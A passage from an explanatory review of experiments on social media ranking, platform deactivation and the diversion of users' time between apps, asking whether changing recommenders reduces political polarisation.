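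Two methods only reordered what people would have seen anyway. "Uprank Bridging" moved posts and comments up if Google's software rated them as compassionate, curious, respectful or well reasoned. "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" also moved insults, threats and moral outrage down. Both methods moved the average item by about 30% of the length of the list, or 15 places in a list of 50.

The competition winners added new posts to the feed. Challenging Stereotypes replaced the most political fifth of the feed, mainly with posts that contradict assumptions about one of the parties. Such a post might say, for example, that Texas produces more solar energy than California. Diverse Approval replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both parties would value, and Add News inserted posts from reliable news outlets.

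| Method | Affective polarisation (SD) | Facebook (minutes a day) | X (minutes a day) | Reddit (minutes a day) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042 | −0.37 | +0.48 | −0.22 |
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.46 | +0.36 | −0.14 |
| Add News | −0.044 | −0.38 | +0.19 | −0.04 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | +0.06 | −0.51 | +0.01 |

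Across all five methods, the index of affective polarisation fell by 0.027 SD, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.003 to 0.051. Only two methods (Add News and Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic) had statistically significant effects individually, but the estimates are too imprecise to rank the methods. The interval for Add News runs from a fall of about 0.01 SD to a fall of 0.08 SD, and the interval for Diverse Approval runs from a fall of 0.05 SD to a rise of 0.02 SD.

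The thermometer gap averaged about 40 degrees and shrank by 1.48, with an interval that just includes zero. Participants became slightly warmer towards the other party and slightly cooler towards their own, but neither change was significant by itself. The published figures imply a p-value of roughly 0.02 for the polarisation index. The researchers had registered ten main outcomes in advance, and this result would not remain significant after a strict correction for testing all ten. The evidence for an effect is suggestive rather than strong, although all five estimates are in the same direction.

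Several other outcomes did not detectably change, including empathy with the other party, support for partisan violence, beliefs about the other side's support for violence, and well-being. News knowledge did not improve, even among people who received extra news. General trust in other people rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale. Participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms (0.038 SD), mainly because of Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Stray and colleagues suggest that bad news can be upsetting, that people may dislike posts that contradict their views, and that posts from unfamiliar accounts may have displaced ones they valued.

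Stray and colleagues report that the methods together reduced time on Facebook by 0.37 minutes a day and on Reddit by 0.20, but increased time on X by 0.32. These figures almost match those for the two reordering methods alone, probably because the other three methods started about a month later and the statistical model had no control participants at the same stage to compare them with. The five separate estimates for X average only 0.13 minutes. Still, four of the five methods increased time on X, so a feed with less hostility or more news need not drive people away, although companies often argue that a less engaging feed would.

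### How much of people's media use changed?

The extension worked only in the Chrome browser on computers. Someone could see the altered Facebook feed at work and the usual one on their phone that evening, so the change was diluted even within a platform. To limit this, the researchers recruited people who said that at least 30% of their social media use was on a computer.

Even so, the extension recorded an average of only about 8.5 minutes a day on the three platforms combined, while about half of the participants said they spent more than 90 minutes a day on social media. People often misjudge how much time they spend, and the 90 minutes could include other platforms, but the altered feeds were probably a small part of most participants' social media use.

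Participants in the six-month experiment had also used altered feeds for only about three to four months by the final survey in mid-January. The reordering methods started in early September, and the others started in early October on X and Reddit and on 21 October on Facebook. Only 3,739 people answered the final survey, although people in the treated and control groups dropped out at similar rates.

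### Was it more effective than changing X alone?

Two experiments leave it unclear whether changing three platforms does more than changing one. Piccardi and colleagues made people 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party by changing X for a week, while Stray and colleagues shrank the thermometer gap by 1.48 degrees by changing three platforms. Both estimates are imprecise, and the confidence interval for the second runs from roughly zero to 3 degrees.

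The two experiments also measured different things, and at different times. Stray and colleagues found no significant change in their own measure of warmth towards the other party. Their final survey in the three-platform experiment came more than two months after the election, while Piccardi and colleagues surveyed people during the campaign, the day after their experiment.

Changing more platforms does not necessarily change more of what people see, and the experiments differed even more in this respect. Participants in the X experiment spent about five times as long on X each day as Stray and colleagues recorded for their participants on Facebook, X and Reddit together. The X intervention also removed nine-tenths of the hostile political posts, whereas none of the five methods in the three-platform experiment aimed to remove nearly all such posts.

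Some participants in the three-platform experiment had not been using X on their computers, so the experiment changed at most Facebook and Reddit for them. Stray and colleagues analysed these people separately and found that affective polarisation fell by 0.015 SD, which was not statistically significant. That implies a fall of about 0.04 SD among people who did use X. The difference could be due to chance, and people who use X may differ from others in other ways. If it is real, X might matter because it has more political content rather than because it was an additional platform.

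### An experiment that would test dilution

A better test would take people who use two platforms, A and B, and randomly assign each person to a change on A, B, both or neither. The change would be the same on both platforms and apply on phones as well as computers. The researchers would also need to measure each person's use of all their news sources.

They would then calculate

interaction = effect of changing both − effect of changing A − effect of changing B

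If other sources only dilute the changes, the effect of changing both platforms is the sum of the effects of changing each alone, so the interaction is zero. If people respond to a change on platform A by looking for the missing material on platform B, the interaction is positive, because changing B as well makes that material harder to find.

Suppose someone sees 100 hostile items a week: 20 on A, 10 on B and 70 elsewhere. Suppose also that halving the total would shrink their thermometer gap by 3 degrees, and that smaller cuts would have proportional effects. Each intervention halves the hostile items on one platform. In the case with displacement, the person looks on B for half of the hostile items they lost on A.

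| Platform changed | Fewer hostile items, dilution only | Fall in gap | Fewer hostile items, with displacement | Fall in gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10 | 0.60 degrees | 5 | 0.30 degrees |
| B | 5 | 0.30 degrees | 5 | 0.30 degrees |
| Both | 15 | 0.90 degrees | 12.5 | 0.75 degrees |

With dilution only, the effect of changing both platforms is exactly the sum of the effects of changing each one alone. With displacement, changing both shrinks the gap by 0.75 degrees, more than the 0.60 degrees the separate effects add up to.

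A positive interaction could also come from a threshold, if neither change is large enough to affect attitudes by itself. Measuring what people see across all their news sources would help to distinguish a threshold from displacement, because only displacement would increase the number of hostile items they see on B. It would also show whether attitudes change in proportion to total exposure, which an interaction of zero cannot prove.

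These effects are hard to detect without very large samples. Thermometer gaps in the three-platform experiment had a standard deviation of 35 degrees, so researchers would need about 48,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the 0.9-degree difference between changing both platforms and changing neither. Adjusting for people's earlier answers would reduce that to about 10,000 if those answers predicted four-fifths of the variation. Detecting the interaction of 0.15 degrees would take nearly seven million people, or 1.4 million with the same adjustment. Only the platforms could run an experiment that large. Outside researchers would do better to test for displacement in what people see, which should change much more than their attitudes.

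The closest existing experiment is in Zengin's *Stop Blaming Social Media for Everything*. In the two weeks before the 2024 US election, Zengin paid a random half of 4,971 people to deactivate Facebook. Zengin also encouraged a separately drawn random half to install an app that reminded them daily to read politically balanced news. This produced the same four groups, but it removed one platform and added a news source instead of changing two recommenders. Neither intervention had much effect.

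### What happens when people leave a platform?

Deactivation removes everything a platform shows, including its recommender's choices. *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest deactivation experiment, which was part of Meta's partnership with outside academics. It included 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. The researchers paid 27% of them $150 to stay off the platform for the six weeks before the election, and paid the rest $25 to stay off for only the first of those weeks. The two groups' access therefore differed for five weeks.

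Leaving Facebook reduced affective polarisation by 0.031 SD, with a confidence interval from almost zero to 0.062. Leaving Instagram reduced it by 0.030 SD. Neither result was statistically significant once the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they tested. They also found no significant effect on issue polarisation and ruled out changes larger than 0.04 SD in either direction.

These effects are about the same size as the 0.027 SD effect that Stray and colleagues found when they altered feeds on computers. The two indexes combine different questions, so the comparison is rough, but it doesn't suggest that removing a platform does much more than changing it.

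An earlier experiment had larger effects. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott et al., 2020), some of the same economists paid Facebook users to leave for about a month before the 2018 midterm elections. Issue polarisation fell by a statistically significant 0.10 SD and affective polarisation by an insignificant 0.06 SD. The study had 2,897 participants, less than a sixth as many as the 2020 experiment's Facebook sample.

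Allcott and colleagues suggest two reasons why issue polarisation fell in 2018 but not in 2020. They asked about different issues in the two years, and people hear about politics from many sources besides social media during a presidential election. In *Facebook went away. Political divides didn't budge*, published by Stanford's economic policy institute (SIEPR), Matthew Gentzkow similarly thinks people may already know enough about political issues in a presidential year for Facebook and Instagram to make little difference.

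This is a form of dilution, in which a platform's share of a person's political information shrinks because everything else becomes more political. It is plausible, but two elections that differed in many other ways are weak evidence for it. Changing X also affected people's feelings even during the 2024 presidential campaign.

Results from France are similar to those from the 2020 US election. Arceneaux, Foucault and colleagues (2024), in *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being*, recruited 2,246 Facebook users before the 2022 presidential election and offered about half of them €80 to deactivate their accounts until after the second round. They found no overall effect on political or social polarisation. They also sent messages encouraging civility and more varied news to some of those who left Facebook, but the messages made no consistent difference.

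The French experiment could easily have missed a small effect. Its sample gave it an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.14 SD, which is more than four times the estimate for leaving Facebook in 2020. Many of the participants assigned to leave Facebook also seem to have kept using it. Only a little over a third said they had not checked their feed at all, although some may have misunderstood the question.

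Researchers have tried something similar with WhatsApp, where messages arrive through chats and groups instead of a ranked feed. In *Reducing Social Media Usage During Elections*, Majumdar, Ventura and colleagues (2025) asked people in India, South Africa and Brazil to limit WhatsApp to five minutes a day, or to stop opening photos and videos on it, for four weeks before elections in 2024. The final sample was 2,220 people. Participants saw less misinformation, incivility and genuine news, but polarisation did not meaningfully change. An experiment before Brazil's 2022 election, *Misinformation Beyond Traditional Feeds*, also reduced how many false rumours people remembered without significantly changing polarisation.

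None of these experiments reduced people's use of all social media at once, which would limit their ability to switch platforms. Rathje, Ašimović and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the Casual Impact of Social Media Reduction Around the Globe*, planned to do this in 23 countries during 2026. They expected more than 8,000 people to take part for two weeks, and their outcomes include exposure to online hostility and attitudes towards other groups. The design won't separate the effects of individual platforms.

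### Removal is not an upper limit

Changing a platform can reduce polarisation more than removing it would if some of what users see there lowers polarisation. Suppose that hostile posts on a platform raise its users' polarisation by 0.10 SD, while friendly contact with people from the other party and balanced news lower it by 0.07 SD. Removing the platform would reduce polarisation by 0.03 SD, but removing only the hostile posts would reduce it by 0.10 SD. A platform could therefore seem nearly harmless in a deactivation experiment even if a better recommender would reduce polarisation considerably.

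People who leave Facebook lose useful information. In the 2020 experiment by Allcott and colleagues, leaving Facebook reduced people's knowledge of recent news by 0.098 SD. It may also have made them better at recognising misinformation, though that result was not significant after correction.

An experiment by Nejla Ašimović and colleagues (2021) gives a clearer example of the effect one platform can have. They had people in Bosnia and Herzegovina leave Facebook during the week around 11 July 2019, when the country commemorates the Srebrenica genocide. Those who left viewed other ethnic groups more negatively afterwards than those who stayed did, contrary to the researchers' expectations.

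The effect came almost entirely from people in areas with little opportunity to meet other ethnic groups. The researchers, quoted in Tech Policy Press' *New Research on Facebook Use in Bosnia and Herzegovina*, suggest that these people may live in "offline echo chambers that are stronger than the ones users find online". People who stayed on Facebook may also have seen members of other groups express regret, while those who left may have talked mainly to their own group about what others had done to them. Arceneaux and colleagues recount this explanation, but nobody has tested it directly.

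*Replicating the Effects of Facebook Deactivation in an Ethnically Polarized Setting* reports a later experiment in Cyprus that did not reproduce the overall effect. Among people who took part in 2021, however, the effect of leaving Facebook again depended on how ethnically mixed their offline contacts were. Neither experiment measured hostility between political parties, and the week of a genocide commemoration is not a typical time. But both experiments suggest that the effect of removing a platform depends on what remains in a person's life, so removing the same platform could help some people and harm others.

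### Changing what people watch on television

Researchers can also change a source that isn't a platform. David Broockman and Joshua Kalla paid regular Fox News viewers to watch CNN for a month. According to Allcott and colleagues, these viewers then reported less trust in Fox News. Broockman and Kalla also found changes in the viewers' factual beliefs and some of their political attitudes.

This comparison is useful because the viewers were used to a channel with a strong political slant, and Americans spend far more of their news time on television than on online sources. If people's other news sources dilute the effect of changing one, replacing hours of partisan television should have more effect than reordering a few minutes of posts. The result fits that prediction but does not confirm it, because watching CNN also exposes people to arguments and stories that a reordered feed might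 never include.

People who left Facebook in 2020 also came to trust political information from it slightly less. Allcott and colleagues suggest that time away may have made them notice how much low-quality material they had been seeing. In both cases, breaking a habit seems to have made people more sceptical of their usual source. That could affect polarisation over several years, but the experiments were too short to test this.

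### Are platforms only a minor cause?

Changing or removing platforms may have had weak effects because platforms never contributed much to polarisation. Levi Boxell, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro have made the best-known case for this view. They compared twelve countries and found no sign that polarisation rose fastest where online news grew most. Their earlier paper, *Greater Internet use is not associated with faster growth in political polarization among US demographic groups* (2017), found that polarisation had risen more among Americans over 65 than among those aged 18 to 39, who used the internet and social media far more.

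The timing also supports them, because affective polarisation in the United States was rising long before Facebook existed. Platforms cannot have caused that earlier rise. Polarisation has grown by an average of 0.021 SD a year since 1978, and the estimated effect of leaving Facebook in 2020 would reverse about a year and a half of growth at that rate.

In *Social Media Alone Isn't Making Us More Intolerant*, Samet, Arriola and Matanock take a similar view of Myanmar. They criticise "convenient assumptions that attribute outsized power to a single social media platform" and call for action offline as well as online.

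However, comparing age groups assumes that platforms mainly affect the people who use them. A retired woman who has never opened Facebook may watch cable news segments about viral posts, listen to a grandson who spends hours on X, and vote for politicians who have learned to write for both platforms. If platforms polarise her in these ways, comparing her with younger people will understate the platforms' effect. Deactivation experiments miss the same indirect influence, because someone who leaves Facebook still lives among people who use it.

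Older and younger people may also have become polarised for different reasons. Partisan television could explain most of the rise among people over 65, while platforms could have contributed to a smaller rise among the young. Comparing growth rates cannot rule this out, because it shows only that polarisation can increase without heavy internet use.

The short length of the experiments also matters. Suppose that after people leave Facebook, their attitudes move 5% of the remaining distance each week towards their eventual level. Five weeks would then capture only 23% of the eventual effect, so the estimated fall of 0.031 SD would grow to about 0.14 SD. At 0.021 SD a year, polarisation rose by about 0.88 SD between 1978 and 2020, so the eventual effect would be roughly a sixth of that rise. It would be nearly a third at the upper end of the confidence interval and near zero at the lower end.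 This calculation is only illustrative, because the 5% is invented and the measures of polarisation are not identical. It shows that the five-week results are compatible with Facebook being either irrelevant or a substantial secondary cause, but they make it hard to argue that Facebook alone accounts for most of the rise.

Even a minor cause may be worth addressing if it is easy to change. Stray and colleagues improved thermometer ratings by 1.5 degrees, while other attempts to reduce partisan hostility improved them by an average of 5.4 degrees, according to a review they cite. But most of those other attempts were single sessions, and the review raised serious doubts about whether their effects would last or could reach many people. A platform, by contrast, can apply a new recommender to all its users and leave it running.

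## Where do users go when one platform changes?

A company can apply a new recommender to all its users, but they may respond by spending less time on the platform. Some of the time they no longer spend there may go to sources that polarise them more. The diversion rate to a source is the share of this time that goes to it. If someone spends 10 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and, as a result, 2 more on YouTube, the diversion rate to YouTube is 20%.

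When individuals cut back on one platform, less than half of the time they free up seems to go to other social apps. The share may be larger when their friends cut back too, though the evidence for this is much weaker. Economists collected most of these data to study competition between companies, so they recorded how long people used each app, not what they saw there.

### How much time leaves?

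How much time moves to other platforms depends first on how many people a change drives away. When Guess and colleagues tested a chronological feed, users moved a good deal of their time elsewhere, some of it to rivals such as TikTok and YouTube. Users moved hardly any time in the experiment that ranked like-minded posts lower or in the one that tested new ranking methods on Facebook, X and Reddit, so time spent elsewhere cannot have offset much of the changes' effects in those two experiments.

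Advertising also offers evidence of how sensitive users are to changes in a platform. Since 2013, Meta has shown no ads to a random group of Facebook users. Goodman, Henry de Frahan and colleagues (2026), in *Consumer Demand and Market Competition with Time-Intensive Goods*, report that in January 2023 these users spent about 2 minutes (9%) more per day on Facebook than users who saw ads. Most people presumably prefer a feed without ads, so if removing all of them makes so little difference, a modest change in ranking may not drive many people away.

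### Paying people to use Facebook or Instagram less

The most detailed diversion rates come from an antitrust case. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Meta, arguing that Facebook and Instagram belonged to a narrow market of apps for keeping up with friends and family, with Snapchat as the main rival. Meta replied that it competed with everything that takes up people's time, including TikTok and YouTube. The economist John List, one of Goodman's co-authors, gave evidence for Meta. He ran an experiment to find out where Meta's users would go.

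In 2023 the researchers recruited 3,500 Facebook users and 2,768 Instagram users with Android phones, and recorded how long they spent on every app. For four weeks they paid a random half of each group $4 for every hour they cut from their use of the platform. After the first week, the people they paid spent 56 fewer minutes a day on Facebook, or 35 fewer on Instagram, than the control groups.

| Where the time went | From Facebook | From Instagram |
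| --- | --- | --- |
| Meta's other app (Instagram or Facebook) | 5% | 13% |
| Snapchat | 1% | 2% |
| TikTok | 5% | 10% |
| YouTube | 8% | 19% |
| "Lifestyle" apps, including X, Reddit and Pinterest | 1% | 4% |
| Web browsers | 10% | 18% |
| Games | 14% | 3% |
| All other apps | 17% | 1% |
| Off the phone | 39% | 29% |

The first four rows together account for about 19% of the time taken from Facebook and 45% of the time taken from Instagram. Many of the individual figures are imprecise. For example, the 95% confidence interval for time off the phone in the Instagram experiment runs from about zero to 59%.

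Very little of the time taken from Facebook seems to have gone to X or Reddit. The estimate for their whole category is 1%, and the upper end of the confidence interval is about 6%. This matters because X is one of the more political platforms.

The data are less informative about other political sources. Time in a browser could include news sites, and time off the phone could be sleep, dinner, television or work on a computer. Someone who replaced an hour of Facebook with a partisan TV news channel would appear in these data to have gone offline.

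Games took the largest share of the use diverted from Facebook of any app category, partly because participants already played them for 75 minutes a day. Relative to earlier use, Instagram gained the most (about 40%), followed by TikTok (27%), YouTube (21%) and games (11%). People also switched more readily to apps they already used. The raw diversion rate from Instagram to Facebook was 21%, but it fell to 13% after Goodman and colleagues adjusted for recruiting too many people who used both. Displacement is therefore probably greatest among people who already have a close alternative on their phones.

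The researchers worked for Meta in the FTC's case against the company, although Meta did not fund the paper. High diversion to TikTok and YouTube helped Meta's argument, so any bias would more likely overstate it than understate it. The court ruled for Meta in November 2025, and the FTC filed a notice of appeal in January 2026.

A payment also gives everyone the same reason to leave, whereas a new recommender mainly drives away people who liked what it removed. Someone who leaves because the feed has less political argument may look for it elsewhere, so List's diversion rates could understate how much time would go to political sources after such a change.

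### Blocking Instagram or YouTube

In *Market Definition in the Attention Economy*, Aridor (2022) blocked apps instead of paying people to avoid them. He recruited participants in 2021, mostly through university research pools, and installed parental-control software on their Android phones. He blocked Instagram for 124 people and YouTube for 127, each for one or two weeks, and left another 123 unrestricted.

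Aridor combines these results with those of a smaller, earlier experiment and estimates that people who lost Instagram spent 4.2 more minutes a day on other social apps, about 18% of the Instagram time they lost. People who lost YouTube spent 4.0 more minutes a day on social apps, about 9% of the YouTube time they lost, but the increase in minutes is not statistically significant. Total phone use fell by 16 minutes a day in the Instagram group and 51 in the YouTube group.

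Participants could still use the blocked service on a computer, but few used it much there. Instagram use on computers rose by 1.6 minutes a day and YouTube use by 9.2. Those who lost YouTube also spent 3.5 more minutes a day on newly installed apps, so some of them seem to have looked for a replacement.

Aridor's estimates for single apps are rough. He put the diversion rate from Instagram to YouTube at zero, but his confidence interval extends to 20%, which includes List's figure of 19%. His estimate for Instagram to Twitter (now X) was 3%, with an interval of 0 to 9%.

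He also asked participants why they used each app. Two-thirds of Twitter users said they used it to get information, compared with 20% of Facebook users and 7% of Instagram users, while 92% of TikTok users said they used it for entertainment. So people who move from Instagram to TikTok are probably not looking for politics, although they may still come across it.

Both experiments changed the behaviour of a few people whose friends carried on as before. Aridor notes that a longer shutdown affecting everyone would probably cause more switching, because people could move to another app with their friends.

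### What if everyone leaves at once?

In January 2025 a US ban on TikTok was approaching, but nobody knew whether it would take effect. Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Markets for Network Goods*, used this uncertainty to compare being the only person to lose an app with losing it along with everyone else. Between 6 and 9 January they surveyed 900 American TikTok users aged 18 to 27, who on average put the chance of a ban at 46%.

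The researchers assigned each person one other app (Instagram, YouTube or Snapchat) and asked how much money they would need to give it up for four weeks. Each person answered for three situations: TikTok stays available, TikTok stays available but the respondent has to leave it, and the government bans TikTok nationwide. If losing TikTok makes someone demand more money to give up Instagram, then Instagram is a substitute for TikTok for that person. To encourage honest answers, the researchers selected one respondent in ten for a possible real payment, based on whichever situation came about.

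BFI's *Measuring Markets for Network Goods* (2025), a research brief on the experiment, gives the average change in the amount people demanded, compared with when they kept TikTok.

| App | Only the respondent loses TikTok | Everyone in the US loses TikTok |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instagram | +$7.50 | +$21.10 |
| YouTube | +$10.60 | +$22.70 |
| Snapchat | −$0.10 | +$7.70 |

Respondents valued all three apps more under a TikTok ban than when only they left TikTok. Snapchat was not a substitute when one person left, but it became one when everybody had to leave. An experiment that removed TikTok from only a few people's phones would not have shown this.

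Bursztyn and colleagues surveyed another 601 young TikTok users in March 2026 to find out why. They asked what would matter most to these users after a ban. Of those assigned to YouTube, 60.5% chose the arrival of TikTok's creators, while 58.8% of those assigned to Snapchat chose the arrival of their friends. For Instagram, 39.6% chose friends and 31.8% chose creators. Creators' moves are a concern for a single-platform intervention because creators could take political material with them.

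The main experiment measured how much people valued each app rather than how long they used it. Its participants were all young iPhone owners willing to give up an app for a month. A ban is also far more drastic than a new ranking, which would give friends and creators much less reason to leave.

### The time-limit challenge

For evidence on time use, Bursztyn and colleagues studied a challenge at the University of Chicago in autumn 2024. The start-up NOMO asked undergraduates to limit their combined use of TikTok and Instagram to an hour a day for two weeks, and offered rewards such as coffee and concert tickets. It recruited largely by word of mouth so that friends would cut back together. About 11% of the university's undergraduates enrolled.

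Compared with the week before, participants spent 31.7 fewer minutes a day on TikTok and Instagram and 27.3 more on other social apps, including YouTube, Snapchat, LinkedIn and X. The increase was 86% of the decrease, a ratio called the diversion rate. The rate was 79% in the first week and 94% in the second, but the sample was too small to tell whether it rose.

Bursztyn and colleagues compare this with a range of 9% to 41% from studies in which people gave up an app individually. The 9% is Aridor's figure for YouTube. The 41% comes from *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025). According to Bursztyn and colleagues, time on other social media rose by 39% (about 8 minutes a day) when people left Instagram and by 41% (about 15 minutes) when they left Facebook. These percentages measure growth in the use of other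 apps, which may differ from the share of the given-up time that moved to them, so they may not be comparable with 86%.

Aridor's figures aren't fully comparable either, because he did not count YouTube as a social app. List's experiment is a closer match, and in it the main alternatives, including YouTube, took 45% of the time people gave up on Instagram. That is about half the rate in the challenge but well above 9%.

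The challenge's lack of a randomised control group is a serious problem. Use of all other apps combined rose by about 44.5 minutes a day, which is 12.8 minutes more than participants gave up on TikTok and Instagram. The challenge may have increased their total phone use, but something unrelated, such as a change in their workload, may also have done so. If the extra 12.8 minutes would have occurred anyway, and were spread across the other apps in the same proportions as the rest of the increase, the diversion rate to social apps would be 61% instead of 86%.

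The sample was also small and unusual. Of the 808 students who enrolled, only 106 provided usable data and had used TikTok or Instagram in the week before. Students who live near their friends may coordinate more easily than most adults. Bursztyn founded NOMO and runs it, Gentzkow advises it, and both hold equity in the company. Bursztyn and colleagues call the comparison with earlier studies suggestive. Measuring how much difference the group makes would require a trial that randomly assigned some groups of friends to cut back together and some individuals to cut back alone.

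India's 2020 ban on TikTok provides evidence on a larger scale. List compared India with a weighted average of other countries where use of Meta's apps had followed a similar path before the ban. Nine months after the ban, Indians were spending over 60% more time on Facebook, while time in the comparison group had not changed. Time on Instagram rose by 150%, compared with about 25% in the comparison group. These figures show that many users moved, but calculating a diversion rate would also require knowing how much time Indians had been spending on TikTok.

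### When a platform or its news disappears

Parler, a social network popular with the American right, went offline in January 2021 after Amazon stopped hosting it. *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media* tracked Parler users in two panels, one desktop and one mobile. The probability of using Parler on a given day fell by 7.4 percentage points on desktop and 17.6 on mobile, while the probability of using other fringe social media rose by 10.9 points on desktop and 15.9 on mobile. Across all fringe sites, including Parler, the net change was small and not statistically significant. Activity on mainstream sites such as YouTube and Twitter didn't detectably change either.

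Parler is the clearest case of users cancelling out an intervention by moving to other sites, at least as measured by activity. But the researchers tracked which sites people used, which can't show whether their views became more or less extreme. Like the banned hate groups described earlier, Parler's users had more reason than ordinary Facebook users to look for a replacement, since they had chosen a fringe network for its politics and similar networks were available.

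TikTok shut down in the United States for only about 14 hours in January 2025. Zhang, writing in the competition policy publication ProMarket, describes how many American users moved to RedNote, a Chinese app for short videos and lifestyle content, and then quickly returned when TikTok did. Large numbers of people can evidently move within days, but such a brief shutdown provides little evidence of where they would settle.

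Two other cases separate the loss of news from the loss of a platform. Since August 2023, Meta has blocked news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada in response to a law requiring it to pay publishers. Canadians can still use both apps and argue about politics there, so they can lose the news without using the platforms less. In Brazil, the Supreme Court suspended X from the end of August to early October 2024, and many users opened accounts on Bluesky, a similar network. Counts of new accounts or lost clicks do not measure how either change affected polarisation. Measuring that would require surveys of the same people before and after the change, and a comparison group that the change did not affect, which is hard to find when the change covers a whole country.

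### When does displacement cancel the gain?

Even a high diversion rate doesn't make an intervention useless, because the time may go to something less polarising. None of these studies calculated how polarising the alternative would have to be, but the arithmetic is simple. Suppose people spend 10 fewer minutes a day on platform A, and 86% of that time goes to platform B. The benefit disappears if 8.6 minutes on B polarise people as much as 10 minutes on A did. Each minute on B would then have to be 10 / 8.6 = 1.16 times as polarising as a minute on A. In general,

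break-even ratio = 1 / diversion rate

At a diversion rate of 41%, B would have to be 2.4 times as polarising per minute, and at 9%, 11 times.

This counts only the minutes that leave. A new ranking also changes the minutes that stay. Suppose someone used to spend 40 minutes a day on A and now spends 30. If q is how polarising a minute on A is after the change, relative to before, and d is the diversion rate, then

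break-even ratio = (40 − 30q) / (10d)

| Diversion rate | Remaining minutes unchanged (q = 1) | Remaining minutes 20% less polarising (q = 0.8) | Remaining minutes 10% more polarising (q = 1.1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 86% | 1.16 | 1.86 | 0.81 |
| 41% | 2.4 | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| 9% | 11 | 18 | 7.8 |

Displacement is much less likely to cancel the gain if the new ranking makes the time users still spend on A less polarising. If the ranking makes that time more polarising, the gain can disappear even when B is less polarising than A, as in the last column of the first row. A chronological feed on Facebook could belong in either column, because it shows more politics but less incivility.

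Displacement matters least when few people leave. If only one of the 40 minutes left A, and the other 39 became 20% less polarising, B would have to be about ten times as polarising as A was before the change to cancel the benefit, even if 86% of the lost minute went to B. Most reranking experiments are closer to this case than to a ban.

Nobody has measured how polarising a minute on each platform is. A crude substitute is the share of political posts, which was about 7% for the median Facebook user in 2020 and about a third for Piccardi and colleagues' participants on X. If only that share mattered, a minute on X would be about five times as polarising as a minute on Facebook, and the gain from people leaving Facebook would disappear if they spent a fifth of the freed time on X. In List's experiment, participants spent about 1% of the freed time, and probably no more than 6%, on X, Reddit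 and similar apps combined.

These diversion rates also weaken one of the warnings from the model of two competing platforms. In the earlier example, a neutral platform lost an eighth of its users' time, all of it to a political platform, and the two camps moved from 0.56 to 0.89 on either side of neutral. If only 45% of the lost time went to the political platform, the share that went from Instagram to its main alternatives, opinions would reach 0.72. At the 19% found for Facebook, they would reach 0.63. Polarisation would still rise in both cases, but by at most half as much. Even these figures are probably too high, because they treat TikTok, YouTube and the other alternatives as if they were all as political as the model's political platform.

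Television could still change this conclusion. If a quarter of the off-phone time in List's Facebook experiment went to partisan news channels, that would be about 10% of the time people gave up. A minute of those channels would then have to be about ten times as polarising as a minute of Facebook to cancel the average reduction in polarisation. But someone who spent all the freed time watching such a channel would end up more polarised if it were even slightly more polarising per minute than Facebook.

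## Would a rule for everyone work differently from an experiment on some users?

A rule for everyone would probably work differently from an experiment on some users, but nobody has measured the difference. The feed experiments changed what some people saw, while their friends and the politicians and news outlets they followed carried on as before. A rule would change everyone's feed and give the people who post a reason to post something else. The effect after everyone has adjusted, called the equilibrium effect, could be larger or smaller than the effect measured in an experiment.

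Some evidence suggests that ranking affects what publishers and parties produce, but there is much less evidence that rival platforms would take up whatever one platform demotes. Neither line of research measures the resulting effects on polarisation.

### What a comparison between users leaves out

An individual-level experiment compares people who have a new feed with people who have the old one, so it misses any effect that both groups share. Suppose again that, in the weighted-average model, half of the influence on each person comes from friends, and that the new feed would shrink the thermometer gap by 4 degrees if everyone had it.

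| Who has the new feed | Fall in gap with the new feed | Fall in gap with the old feed | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A handful of users | 2 degrees | 0 | 2 degrees |
| A random half of users | 3 degrees | 1 degree | 2 degrees |
| Everyone | 4 degrees | – | – |

Both experiments would find an effect of 2 degrees, half of what a rule would achieve. When half of users have the new feed, people with the old one change too, because many of their friends have switched. Statisticians call this interference.

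Interference can also make the measured difference smaller. Suppose the old feed contains 15 hostile posts a day and the new one hides nine-tenths of them, leaving 1.5. Then suppose enough people switch to the new feed that posters write a third fewer hostile posts. The old feed now contains 10 a day and the new one 1. The difference between the groups falls from 13.5 posts to 9, although both groups see fewer hostile posts than before.

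In the existing experiments, any effect from friends also having the new feed was probably negligible. If one user in 10,000 has the new feed, someone with 300 randomly chosen friends has only a 3% chance of having even one friend with it. The larger problem is that the experiments changed the feeds of too few people to affect what anyone else posted.

Experiments on some users could not change which posts became popular. *Ranking for engagement*, by Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, models a loop in which users' reactions make a post more visible and its visibility brings more reactions. In the model, giving more weight to likes and reshares increases misinformation and polarisation. Changing the feed for a few thousand people would leave that loop running for everyone else, and those few thousand would still receive many of the posts it had made popular.

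Stray and colleagues suspect that they measured equilibrium effects, because their participants had months to adjust and users take about three months to respond to platform changes. But this covers only the participants' own adjustment. They expect that polarisation would fall further if a platform adopted their methods, because of network effects and new incentives for creators, and because the methods would also reach phones, though they cannot test this with their data.

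### Ranking as a reward

Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that research has concentrated on whether a ranked feed changes the person looking at it. People who post also learn from ranking "what travels", which gradually changes the posts available to everyone. An experiment could find weak effects on beliefs over three months even if this effect is large, because both groups draw on the same supply of posts.

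Clementson writes about misinformation, but the argument applies equally well to hostility. In *Do We Need a Distributive Politics of Attention?*, Törnberg (2026) similarly argues that media change politics mainly by changing how politicians compete to be heard, and that this competition favours those who name enemies and break taboos.

For one platform to polarise a country in this way, its ranking has to favour divisive posts, and producers have to respond by making more of them. The material then has to reach people and affect how they feel about the other side.

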